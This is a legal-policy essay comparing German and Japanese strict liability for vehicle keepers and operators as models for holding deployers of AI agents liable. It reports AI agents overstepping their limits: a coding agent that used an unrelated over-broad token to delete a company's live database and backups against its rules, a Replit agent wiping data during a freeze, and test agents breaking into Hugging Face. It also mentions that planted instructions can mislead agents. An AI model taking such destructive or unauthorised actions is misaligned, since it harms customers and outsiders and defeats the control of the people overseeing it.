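# Strict Liability for Vehicle Operators as a Model for Those Who Run AI Agents

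## Strict liability, fault and the people behind an AI agent

Strict liability is a legal rule that makes people pay for harm they have caused, even if they took reasonable care. In most of continental Europe it governs motor vehicles, so a pedestrian hurt by a car can claim from whoever runs the car without showing that anyone drove badly. England still requires fault (Wagner, 2012, *Strict Liability*), so an injured person there has to show that somebody was careless. Countries with strict liability for vehicles generally also make insurance compulsory, so that there is money to pay claims.

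An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills, with little human supervision. Agents occasionally cause damage that nobody asked for. If the vehicle rule applied to agents, the person or organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes (the deployer) would pay for the harm it does to others, however careful the deployer had been. The rule is meant to compensate victims and give deployers a financial reason to run safer agents.

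### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which programmers use for testing, when it found a login credential that did not match. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation on the account, including deletion. Railway's interface required no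 confirmation, and a single command deleted the live data in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model writes it after the fact. According to Crane, though, the listed rules did match both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own settings for the project.

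PocketOS lost its records, fell back on a three-month-old backup and expected to spend weeks reconciling its accounts with its payment processor. Its customers, the car rental firms, had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, and spent the day rebuilding their bookings by hand from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later found the data, so the remaining loss was a weekend of disruption and unpaid labour. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the restoration took half an hour once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

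Only the customers' loss raises a question of liability to others. A company that wrecks its own data with its own tools already bears the cost, much as a driver does who reverses into their own gatepost. It may have a claim against a supplier, but it needs no court to make it feel the loss. (PocketOS therefore had a strong reason to protect that database before anyone threatened to sue, and the deletion happened anyway. Anyone who expects liability to make deployers careful has to reckon with that.)

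### Who stands behind an agent

PocketOS was the deployer. The developers were Anthropic, which made the model, and the maker of Cursor, which built the agent product around it. The user was whoever gave the agent its task that afternoon. The victims were the rental firms and, indirectly, the people at their counters. Railway, which owned the system the agent acted on, fits none of these roles.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, divides control of an agent among developers, deployers and users. Developers set the agent's default behaviour, including whether it stops to ask for confirmation. The deployer supplies the credentials and decides which systems the agent can reach. The user makes the immediate request, which may be harmless. At PocketOS the request was harmless and the written rules forbade destructive commands, but the token permitted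 them and determined how much damage was possible.

Victims also differ in how closely they are connected to the deployer. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, whose terms would shape any claim they made, but the people waiting for their cars did not. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's analysis that businesses can agree among themselves who pays when an agent goes wrong, but that such agreements do not bind consumers. The most distant victims are complete outsiders. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

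These issues matter more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps towards the user's goal, whereas a conventional script follows the steps its author wrote. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts an agent with a chatbot that drafts an email, which the user reads before deciding whether to send it. An agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase before anyone looks. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system handled the deletion request exactly as it would have handled one from a programmer or an automated script. But a programmer who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's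 Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes an agent that splits a job among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what did which part.

### Four kinds of liability, one accident

Suppose a florist's employee, driving the florist's van, fails to stop at a crossing and breaks a pedestrian's leg. What the pedestrian has to prove depends on whom she sues and under which rule.

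The ordinary rule is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, lists the elements. An injured pedestrian who sues a driver must show that he owed her a duty of care, which every motorist owes to pedestrians, and that he breached it, perhaps by looking at his phone. She must also show that she suffered an injury the law recognises and that the breach caused it. This means that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was the sort of result he could reasonably have anticipated. If the driver did everything a careful driver would do, he is not liable for her injury.

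The driver may have no money, so she turns to the florist. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee. She still has to prove everything about the driver's carelessness, and also that he was on the florist's business at the time, but she does not have to prove that the florist was at fault. If the driver had taken the van on an errand of his own, the florist would ordinarily owe nothing.

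If the brakes failed, the claim is one of product liability, which makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. The driver's conduct no longer matters, but she has to prove that the brakes were defective when the van was sold and that the defect broke her leg. In principle she need not show that the manufacturer was careless, though Wagner doubts that this is true for every kind of defect. He agrees that the maker is liable regardless of care when a well-run factory turns out a faulty part. But a court can identify a bad design or a missing warning only by asking what a diligent manufacturer would have done, which is the same question it asks in negligence.

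Strict liability can also fall on whoever runs the van, in this case the florist. Lawyers count product liability as a kind of strict liability too, but from here on "strict liability" on its own means the liability of the person who runs the dangerous thing. The injured pedestrian has to prove that the van broke her leg while in use. Proving that the driver was alert and the servicing faultless doesn't help the florist. Her own behaviour still counts, as Wagner notes, and she may recover less if she stepped out without looking.

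The rules differ most when nobody did anything wrong. If the driver was attentive, the garage had serviced the brakes the week before, and engineers find no flaw in the wreck, the pedestrian bears the cost of her leg injury under negligence, vicarious liability and product liability, but the florist pays under strict liability.

### What fault and defect leave uncovered

If an agent harms an outsider, as the van harmed the pedestrian, the first obstacle to a negligence claim against the deployer is showing that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an agent may take hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, not all of which its user can foresee. The same paper expects this obstacle to shrink as the typical failures become common knowledge, which is already happening. Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from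 the coding platform Replit had wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. A deployer in 2026 can hardly call such a deletion unimaginable. Yao accepts that courts could treat failures of this kind as foreseeable in general, but objects that this establishes only a duty to be careful and leaves open how to divide the fault among several parties.

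California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still contest causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of others. The section does not change the victim's burden of proving carelessness.

A court could decide either way on whether PocketOS was careless. Crane says in his defense that he paid for the most capable model on sale, wrote explicit safety rules and used the product as its vendors recommend. But a powerful token was in a file that the agent could read, and Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the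 choice obvious. PocketOS is therefore an imperfect example of a careful deployer whose agent still does harm. A clearer example would be a deployer that used narrow tokens, kept backups elsewhere and required human approval for anything irreversible, but whose agent found a harmful route that nobody had thought to block.

Vicarious liability fits worse, because it needs an employee who has committed a wrong. An AI agent is not a person in law: it can cause harm, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) puts the difficulty, without being responsible for it. Courts could extend the employer's rule by analogy. But the usual test of employment, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is control over the manner of the work as well as its result, and the attraction of an agent is that nobody has to control the manner. Yao compares a user who sets only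 the goal to a client who hires an independent contractor, and such a client generally does not pay for the contractor's wrongful methods. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws the uncomfortable conclusion that an organisation can profit from an autonomous system whose very autonomy shields it from this kind of liability. (Other analogies, dogs among them, compete with the employee.)

The remaining option is to sue the developer over a defect in the software. *Operational Agency* reports that American courts often decline to treat software as a product, which leaves the claimant to prove negligence. By contrast, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software in products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose,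 or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. An unprompted deletion might well count as such a malfunction. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and it escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

Wagner's distinction also matters more for models than for vans. Every copy of a model is the same, so no single copy has a manufacturing defect. A claimant will usually have to challenge the design, and one disastrous action among a great many harmless ones does not show that a diligent developer would have built the model differently. The Directive also compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally, so the rental firms could not use it to recover for their missing bookings.

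*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools, since makers answer for defects, users answer for careless use, and courts decide what was reasonable. That is surely right for many accidents, but it is less convincing once one separates two situations that both get called a "gap". In the first, a party was at fault but the victim cannot prove it, because the logs are missing or the defendant has them. Better rules of evidence can fix that. Yao, for instance, would let courts draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records of what its agent did. In the second, the deployer was careful and nobody could establish a defect in the model. Rules of evidence cannot help there, because there is nothing to prove, and the loss stays with a person who neither ran the agent nor gained from it.

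The PocketOS case does not show how common the second situation is. Railway removed the immediate danger within days by delaying such deletions for 48 hours, so an easy precaution was available. But it was Railway's to take, and Railway was neither the deployer nor the developer.

### The question and its parts

Countries with strict liability for vehicles deal with both situations by making the keeper or operator pay. The same rule for AI agents would compensate victims almost by definition, provided the deployer has the money or the insurance. Whether it would also improve safety depends on whether deployers who must pay for every harm would run their agents more carefully, or run fewer of them, than deployers who must pay only for harms caused by carelessness.

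The answer depends on the details of the rule, beginning with who counts as the operator when a small firm sets the task, the maker of Cursor writes the standing instructions and Anthropic trains the model. The rule also has to specify which harms it covers. A broken leg is an easy case, but a business that loses its booking records for a Saturday mostly loses time and revenue, and the Congressional Research Service notes that American courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss. A deployer might still have a defence if an intruder hijacked its agent. Insurers would have to price the risk that one fault in a popular model will harm thousands of policyholders in the same week. Once a deployer in PocketOS's position, or its insurer, has paid the victims, it will want to know how much it can recover from the developer, or from a company like Railway that could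 have prevented the loss more cheaply.

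## How Germany makes the vehicle keeper pay without fault

Germany has settled most of these details for motor vehicles. The rules fill a few short sections of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes, known in English as the Road Traffic Act. They make the vehicle's keeper (*Halter*) pay for injuries and damage without any inquiry into fault. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has the power of disposal over it, often but not always the owner. (Eileen Flügel's English translation, *Road Traffic Act*, has "vehicle holder" for the same person.)

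The German parliament changed the Act in 2017 and 2021 to allow vehicles that drive themselves, and both times it left the keeper liable. German keepers therefore already pay for harm caused by a machine's decisions, much as deployers would if the rule applied to AI agents.

### The basic rule and its limits

Under section 7(1), if a vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property while in operation, its keeper must pay compensation. For an injury, the keeper pays medical costs, lost earnings and a reasonable sum for pain. After a death, the keeper pays for the funeral, the support the dead person owed dependants, and the grief of close relatives. The section does not cover purely financial losses. A shopkeeper who loses customers because a wrecked lorry blocks the street has no claim, since the lorry did not injure her or damage her property.

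The keeper has one general defence, force majeure, in section 7(2). *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany* (Magnus, 2019) describes it as a cause from outside the vehicle that nobody could have foreseen, or avoided even with the utmost care. Magnus's examples are a bolt of lightning, an avalanche where nobody expects one, and a stranger who deliberately cuts the brake line. Courts rarely accept the defence. One refused it to the keeper of a parked trailer that a heavy storm had blown into a car, in particular because the media had warned of the storm the day before. A failure inside the vehicle never qualifies, however unforeseeable, and Magnus counts malfunctions of an automated driving system as such failures. A keeper therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the software behaved unexpectedly, which is the excuse a deployer would most naturally offer for an AI agent.

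Under Section 7(3), someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, such as a thief, is liable in the keeper's place. The keeper is also liable if their own fault made the theft possible, for example because they left the keys in the ignition. A keeper who hired the driver or handed over the vehicle voluntarily remains liable. This includes someone who lends a car to a friend, even if the friend takes it somewhere the keeper had forbidden.

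Section 8 excludes strict liability for accidents caused by vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour on level ground, such as some farm machines. A person who was helping to operate the vehicle, such as its driver, cannot claim, and neither can the owner of goods in the vehicle, unless a passenger was wearing or carrying them. Under section 9, the victim's carelessness reduces the award. For damaged property, the carelessness of whoever had control of it counts too, so an owner who lends a bicycle to a friend recovers less for it if the friend rides through a red light.

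Section 12 caps the keeper's liability for one accident at 5 million euros for all deaths and injuries together and 1 million euros for property damage. The caps do not apply to armoured tracked vehicles. Magnus describes them as the trade-off for liability without proof of fault. A victim whose losses exceed the caps can still sue under the general rule in the Civil Code, which has no such limit, but must then prove fault.

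Under section 18, the driver is also liable unless he proves that he was not at fault. In the earlier example of the florist's van, the employee owes nothing if he shows that he drove carefully, but the florist, as keeper, must still pay.

When two vehicles collide, section 17 divides the loss between their keepers, mainly according to how far each vehicle caused it. A keeper owes the other nothing if the accident was unavoidable, meaning that the keeper and driver both took every care the situation required and nothing in the vehicle was defective or failed. Magnus describes the standard as that of an ideal driver who allows for other people's mistakes. This excuse works only against another keeper or an owner who is not the keeper, so a pedestrian can still claim from the keeper of a perfectly driven car.

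### How the courts identify the keeper and the risk of operation

The leading cases come from the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a government bill on electric scooters, summarises several of them. In 2007 the court confirmed that ownership does not decide who the keeper is. A firm that leases a van for several years, pays its running costs and sends it out each morning is ordinarily the keeper, even if a bank owns the van. A customer who rents an electric scooter for ten minutes is only its driver, and the rental company remains the keeper. According to Magnus, what matters is the power to determine when the vehicle is used and by whom, so a keeper does not have to control how it moves.

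The words "during the operation" are harder to apply. Courts read them as covering the special danger a vehicle poses, which German lawyers call its operating risk (*Betriebsgefahr*). In 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof required the accident to be closely connected, in place and time, to a particular process of operating the vehicle or a particular piece of its equipment. A vehicle can be in operation without moving, as when a badly parked car endangers passing traffic.

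Under section 7, the courts hold the keeper liable if the source of the danger lies in the vehicle. If an arsonist sets fire to a parked car and the flames damage the one beside it, the keeper is not liable, because the arsonist used the car for his own purpose. If a short circuit in the car's battery starts the fire, the keeper is liable, whether it breaks out before, during or after a journey. But the Bundesgerichtshof held in 2023 that if a battery explodes after someone has removed it from the vehicle, for instance to charge it, the harm is no longer connected to the vehicle's operation.

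Operating risk also affects how much of the loss each side bears after a collision. A heavy lorry carries more of this risk than a small car, and a keeper who did nothing wrong may recover less than the full loss because their own vehicle added to the danger. German lawyers disagree about how to apply this to automated cars. Magnus reports a proposal by Gail that where the keepers of two similar conventional cars would split a loss equally, the keeper of an automated car should bear 60 per cent and the keeper of a conventional car 40, because people expect automated cars to drive more safely. Magnus objects that if automated cars reduce accidents, their keepers should bear a smaller share, and that a larger share is fair only where the automation made the particular situation more dangerous. His view fits the idea of operating risk better, because expecting a car to be safe does not make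 it more dangerous.

### The reforms of 2017 and 2021

The 2017 reform allowed cars that can drive themselves but still need a driver. The driver may look away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over at once when the system asks, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Whoever switches the system on counts as the driver, even when not steering. Parliament left the liability rules almost unchanged, except that it doubled the caps for accidents caused by the automated function, to 10 million euros for harm to people and 2 million for property damage. According to Magnus, the official reason was a lack of experience with such accidents. An automated car that went out of control might hurt many more people than a conventional one before anybody could stop it, and he thinks it right that the first victims should not bear the unforeseen costs of a new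 technology.

In 2021 parliament went further and allowed vehicles with no driver, within operating areas that the authorities have approved. It also created the role of technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a human who can switch the vehicle off and authorise unusual manoeuvres. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the driverless vehicle can get past only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop somewhere safe, propose a way round and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole journey. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop instead.

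The keeper of such a vehicle must have its driving systems serviced regularly and ensure that somebody does the supervisor's job. The keeper must also store thirteen kinds of data, including the software version and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and must disclose them to people who need them for a claim under section 7. Missing logs are one of the main obstacles to proving fault in cases involving AI agents, so the duty to store and disclose data may be as useful a precedent as the liability itself.

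The reform extended the doubled liability caps to driverless operation, and the exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour no longer covers a vehicle that is driving itself. Without the second change, the keeper of a very slow driverless shuttle would have been liable only if at fault. In the current text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, which includes amendments up to May 2026, the caps are the same as in 2021, and "highly or fully automated" is now "automated".

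### A shuttle accident, section by section

Suppose a town's transport company leases a driverless shuttle, which carries paying passengers along an approved route at no more than 18 kilometres per hour. The software misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, a fault that no service check could have revealed, and the shuttle swerves across the road. It knocks down a cyclist and hits an oncoming car, injuring the cyclist and all twelve passengers but not the car's driver.

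The transport company is the keeper, whoever owns the shuttle, because it runs the shuttle on its own account and decides when it goes out. It is liable to the cyclist and the passengers under section 7(1). Force majeure is no defence because the fault was inside the vehicle, and the shuttle's low speed is no longer a defence either. The company also cannot use its ticket terms to exclude or limit this liability towards paying passengers, because section 8a forbids commercial carriers to do so. Under section 7, a passenger can claim for the laptop that broke on her knees, but a shop cannot claim for its parcel in the luggage rack.

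If the cyclist had ridden out without looking, she would recover less. She must also report the accident to the company within two months of learning about her loss and who is liable, unless the company already knows about the accident.

If the driver of the oncoming car did everything an ideal driver could have done, the company bears all the damage to that car. It cannot argue that the accident was unavoidable for it, because its vehicle failed. The passengers, however, could claim from the keeper of the oncoming car, since the collision happened during the operation of both vehicles. That blameless keeper would have to pay them and then recover the money from the company.

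The shuttle has no driver who could be liable under section 18. The technical supervisor, who sits in a control room, is not a driver, so the victims could sue her only under the Civil Code. They would have to prove that she was careless, but she did nothing wrong. Under the Act, the victims can therefore claim only from the keeper, whereas after an ordinary bus accident they could also claim from the driver, who would be presumed to be at fault.

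The cap for harm to people starts at 10 million euros. For paid transport, it rises by 600,000 euros for each injured passenger beyond the eighth. The four passengers above that number add 2.4 million, which brings the cap to 12.4 million. If the thirteen injured people had claims totalling 15.5 million, each would receive 80 per cent of their claim. They could recover the rest only from someone who was at fault.

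If an intruder had taken over the shuttle through its radio link, section 7(3) would arguably make the intruder liable instead of the company, unless the company's own carelessness had let the intruder in, in which case both would be liable. The intruder would be unlikely to be found or to be able to pay 12.4 million euros.

### Why the keeper pays although nobody drives

It looks unfair that the transport company in this example pays for a mistake it could not have discovered, in software it did not write and cannot change. When a person drives, the keeper is usually the driver or someone who chose the driver. In a driverless vehicle, the manufacturer has in effect made the driving decisions in advance for every copy of the vehicle. A family that one day owned such a car would have even less influence over it than the transport company, which at least chooses the supervisor. One can argue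 that the manufacturer should pay instead, because only the manufacturer can make the vehicle drive better.

The keeper's liability never depended on driving, which partly explains why no new rule was necessary. The florist pays even when the employee is driving, and the Act deals with the driver separately, so parliament could allow driverless vehicles without changing section 7. This does little to show that the existing rule is fair.

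Magnus points out that the keeper lacks the defences a manufacturer has in product liability, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect when the vehicle was sold. Victims therefore claim from the keeper even when the vehicle was defective, and the keeper's insurer can then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. For this reason, Magnus considers the existing rules sufficient for automated cars. He was writing before the 2021 reform, about cars that still had a driver, but his argument is if anything stronger for driverless cars, because the victim has one fewer person to sue.

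The German government used similar reasoning in its bill to make keepers strictly liable for electric scooters, which they also do not drive themselves. The scooters cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, so the old exemption covered them, and anyone they injured had to prove fault. The insurance plate on a rented scooter identifies the rental company but not the rider, who has often gone. Even victims who traced the rider of a badly parked scooter regularly lost in court, because a storm or a passer-by could just as easily have knocked it over. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, rental scooters made up about a fifth of the 990,000 scooters insured in 2023 but caused around 40 per cent of the harm to third parties.

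*Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (Bundesrat, 2026) records that the Bundestag adopted the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026. *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, let it pass on 25 September. The law takes effect on the first day of the quarter after its official publication. Motorised wheelchairs and slow farm and building machines keep the exemption.

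The government gave two further reasons for choosing the keeper. Rental companies take most of the profit from their fleets, so they should carry the risk. And a company that pays for accidents will add scooters only where the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost of accidents and of preventing them. This second argument, for which the bill cites Wagner's textbook, concerns the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity someone does, as distinct from how carefully they do it. The bill's own figures make the argument less persuasive, because the added costs are too small to keep many scooters off the pavement. Private owners pay 25 to 35 euros a year for scooter insurance, and the government expects the new liability to add a few euros to that and to have at most a slight effect on rental prices.

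Like a scooter company, a shuttle company is easy to find, insured and paid for what its vehicles do. It also has more control than the objection allows, since it chooses the route, the hours, the number of vehicles and the people who supervise them, and it can refuse to buy a model with a bad record. But it cannot repair the software. There is a good case for making the company pay the cyclist first, because she would otherwise have to sue a manufacturer over a program she knows nothing about, but this does not settle who should ultimately bear the loss. If no one could have discovered the fault when the shuttle went on sale, a product liability claim fails, and the company and its insurer bear the cost.

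## How Japan makes the vehicle operator pay unless it proves three things

Japan gives people injured on the road almost the same protection as Germany, where the keeper's fault is irrelevant. Japan does let the operator (the person who puts a vehicle into operation for their own benefit) escape liability, but only with proof that is hard to obtain.

The rule is Article 3 of a 1955 statute, whose official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents* (1955). If the operation of a vehicle kills or injures another person, the operator must pay compensation unless the operator proves all of the following:

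- The operator and the driver took due care in operating the vehicle.
- The victim, or a third party other than the driver, acted intentionally or negligently.
- The vehicle had no defect in its structure or function.

### Why careful operators still pay

Article 3 is formally a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed. An expert explains it that way in *関係者、関係団体からのヒアリング結果*, a record of hearings on automated driving held by Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省). The rule presupposes a careless driver, but the victim does not have to prove the carelessness, and the operator is liable for the driver much as an employer is liable for an employee.

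An operator who proves that it took care may still have to pay. Suppose the florist's van from the earlier example breaks a pedestrian's leg in Tokyo, and the florist can show that the driver was attentive and the van sound. The florist still has to pay unless it can also prove that the pedestrian or somebody else did something wrong. The operator therefore pays for an accident that is nobody's fault, as it would under strict liability. It also pays for an accident that nobody can explain, because it has to prove every point.

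For this reason, the transport ministry's expert panel on automated driving describes Article 3 as effectively no-fault liability in *自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会 報告書* (2018). The law firm Freshfields prefers "semi-strict" in *Autonomous driving in Japan* (2020). The weaker term has some merit, because if a pedestrian runs out in front of a carefully driven van that is free of defects, a Japanese operator who can prove these facts owes nothing. In Germany, the pedestrian's carelessness would ordinarily only reduce the award.

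The proof about defects gives operators a second, limited way to avoid liability. A district court held in 1972 that a defect counts even if ordinary servicing could not have revealed it. But the Tokyo High Court held in 1973 that a defect does not count if nobody could have detected that it might exist with the engineering knowledge of the time. German keepers have no such defence. Japanese operators who use it must still prove that somebody else was at fault. According to the 2018 panel, operators in practice are liable for defects whatever caused them and whenever they arose.

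### Control and benefit

Courts decide who the operator is by asking who controlled the vehicle's operation and who benefited from it. An owner normally meets both tests, but an employed driver does not, because the Act defines a driver as someone who drives for another person's benefit. A victim who wants to sue the driver has to do so under the Civil Code.

Control does not depend on permission. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled on cases where an employee takes the firm's car without asking and injures someone. The firm is still the operator if it has a close relationship with the driver, such as employment, and the trip looks from the outside like one made for the firm, given how people ordinarily used and looked after the car.

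Several people can be operators of the same vehicle. Freshfields counts both father and son as operators when the father lends the son his car, and a rental company can share the role with its customers. This limits who can claim, because Article 3 protects only "another person", which excludes the operator and the driver. In 1997 the Supreme Court made an exception for a customer of a service that drives people's cars for them. The customer was also an operator, but had only indirect control compared with the service, so could count as another person.

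A thief takes over the control and benefit of a car, so an owner who looked after it properly is no longer its operator. An owner who leaves the key in the ignition for hours, on the street or anywhere else strangers can enter, remains liable. The 2018 panel cites a 1982 Supreme Court decision for this rule and treats such an owner as having tolerated the theft or neglected a duty to secure the car.

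### Property damage

Article 3 covers only death and bodily injury. Under Article 4, the Civil Code governs everything else, so the owner of a damaged car or wall has to prove negligence.

Freshfields uses a hypothetical accident to show how liability for injuries differs from liability for property damage. The steering of a partly automated car malfunctions while the owner's son is at the wheel. The car warns him, but he is distracted and fails to take over, and it hits another vehicle. Father and son are both liable for the other driver's injuries, because neither can prove that the car had no defect. For the damage to the other vehicle, the son is probably liable because he ignored the warning, but the father probably is not, because he did nothing careless. If the car had needed no driver, the other vehicle's owner could have sued only the manufacturer.

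A claim against the maker is difficult because the claimant must prove a defect under the Product Liability Act. Sato and Iino point out in *Latest legal trends in Japan on automated vehicles* that the Act does not treat software itself as a product. Courts also judge whether a defect existed at delivery, even if the maker updated the software years later.

In Digital Agency's *Fourth Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Approaches to Social Rules* (2024), Professor Goto, who advised the government on civil liability, made a practical case for treating property damage differently from personal injury. Cars mostly damage other cars and roadside buildings, whose owners tend to have their own insurance, whereas pedestrians can hardly be expected to have it. Some insurers also sell motorists extra cover that pays the victim when the motorist is not liable.

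Article 3 as written is a poor template for AI agents because it covers only bodily injury. The rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS case suffered no such injury, so under a rule copied from Article 3 they would still have to prove that PocketOS was careless.

### The 2018 panel and automated driving

The transport ministry convened its panel in November 2016 to decide whether Article 3 still made sense once software did the driving. The panel considered vehicles up to Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation and focused mainly on Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may need a human to take over, and a Level 4 vehicle needs no human within its approved conditions. The panel did not consider Level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere.

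Its members compared three schemes, all of which kept the operator liable to the victim. The first would have changed only one thing, giving insurers better means of recovering money from manufacturers. Under the second, manufacturers would also have paid part of the compulsory insurance premium. The third would have made manufacturers strictly liable alongside the operator for accidents that happened while the system was driving.

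Supporters of the third scheme argued that an owner cannot influence a defect in the driving system, and that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the accident. Opponents replied that the scheme would burden manufacturers for as long as a car stayed on the road, and that it largely duplicated product liability. They also saw no good reason to treat automated cars differently from other products, or carmakers differently from the firms that supply the parts.

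The panel chose the first scheme. Some members reasoned that whoever keeps a dangerous thing should answer for the harm it does, and that whoever profits from it should bear the losses. Neither principle depends on who is steering. Some also read recent court decisions as showing that control need not be physical. The panel's conclusion gave five reasons: owners and transport companies still have control and benefit, victims get paid quickly, the alternatives raise hard problems, other major countries were not planning to charge manufacturers in advance, and the insurance system has to work while automated and ordinary cars share the road. The panel did not include among these reasons that owners would prevent more accidents. Japan's decision is therefore good evidence that operator liability is a convenient way to compensate people, but little evidence that such liability makes machines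 safer.

The panel also adapted the three proofs. While the system is driving, the operator no longer has a duty to watch the road but must still maintain the vehicle, which may include installing software updates and having repairs done when the system indicates they are needed. A wrong map or a lost connection does not automatically excuse the operator. Developers should expect such failures and build vehicles that stay safe when they happen, for instance by stopping at the roadside. A vehicle that cannot do this may count as defective.

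An owner injured by their own car while it is driving itself cannot claim compensation under Article 3, even though they had no more control than a passenger. The panel rejected an analogy with the driving service in the 1997 case, because software is not a second operator from whom the owner could claim. Such owners have to rely on their accident insurance or on claims against the seller or manufacturer.

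### Hacked vehicles

The panel treated a hacked car like a stolen one. When a hacker takes over the driving, the owner generally loses control of the car and the benefit of using it, so the owner is no longer the operator and doesn't need to prove the three things. A government compensation programme pays the injured, as it does after accidents with stolen cars, and may seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect let the hacker in.

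An owner who neglected necessary security measures may remain liable, just as an owner who left the key in the ignition may. The panel did not define which measures are necessary and expected them to change with the technology.

This reasoning fits an intruder who takes over the steering better than one who feeds the car false data. Someone who plants false map data arguably leaves the owner in control. The panel's view of bad data would then apply, and the owner would probably have to pay. The distinction would matter a good deal for AI agents, because an attacker can mislead an agent with a planted instruction without taking over the deployer's account.

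### The Digital Agency's group

In December 2023 the government set up a second body under its Digital Agency, the sub-working group on social rules for autonomous vehicles. The Digital Agency's *Study of Approaches to Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) records the reasons that Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, gave at the group's opening. After a self-driving vehicle had a minor collision in the Tokyo Olympic village, it took an extremely long time to settle who was responsible, and Kono feared that such uncertainty was scaring companies away. He wanted predictable rules and full relief for victims.

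The group paid more attention to prevention than the 2018 panel had. At the March 2024 meeting, Goto compared three systems. Making manufacturers liable instead of operators would give the clearest incentive to the party with the most control over safety. A public compensation fund, combined with immunity for manufacturers who met the safety regulations, would prevent accidents only as well as the regulations did. Keeping the operator liable would influence manufacturers only if operators and their insurers could actually recover money from them. Goto added that this recovery matters less when the robotaxi company and the manufacturer belong to the same corporate group.

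Takahashi, another member, saw a drawback in letting operators be sued over driving they did not control, but still considered operator liability the most effective system for victims. The insurers' representative largely agreed. Inadani, who wanted strict liability for whoever can manage the risks of an AI system, asked in what sense a passenger in a self-driving car controls anything. At the next meeting, recorded in the Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules* (2024), Harada sketched a fund that users, manufacturers and the state would all pay into, for accidents whose cause is hard to identify. Manufacturers with better safety ratings would pay less. Investigators' findings would change the shares for the following year, but not who paid for the accident under investigation. Harada conceded that the fund was an ideal with little chance of adoption.

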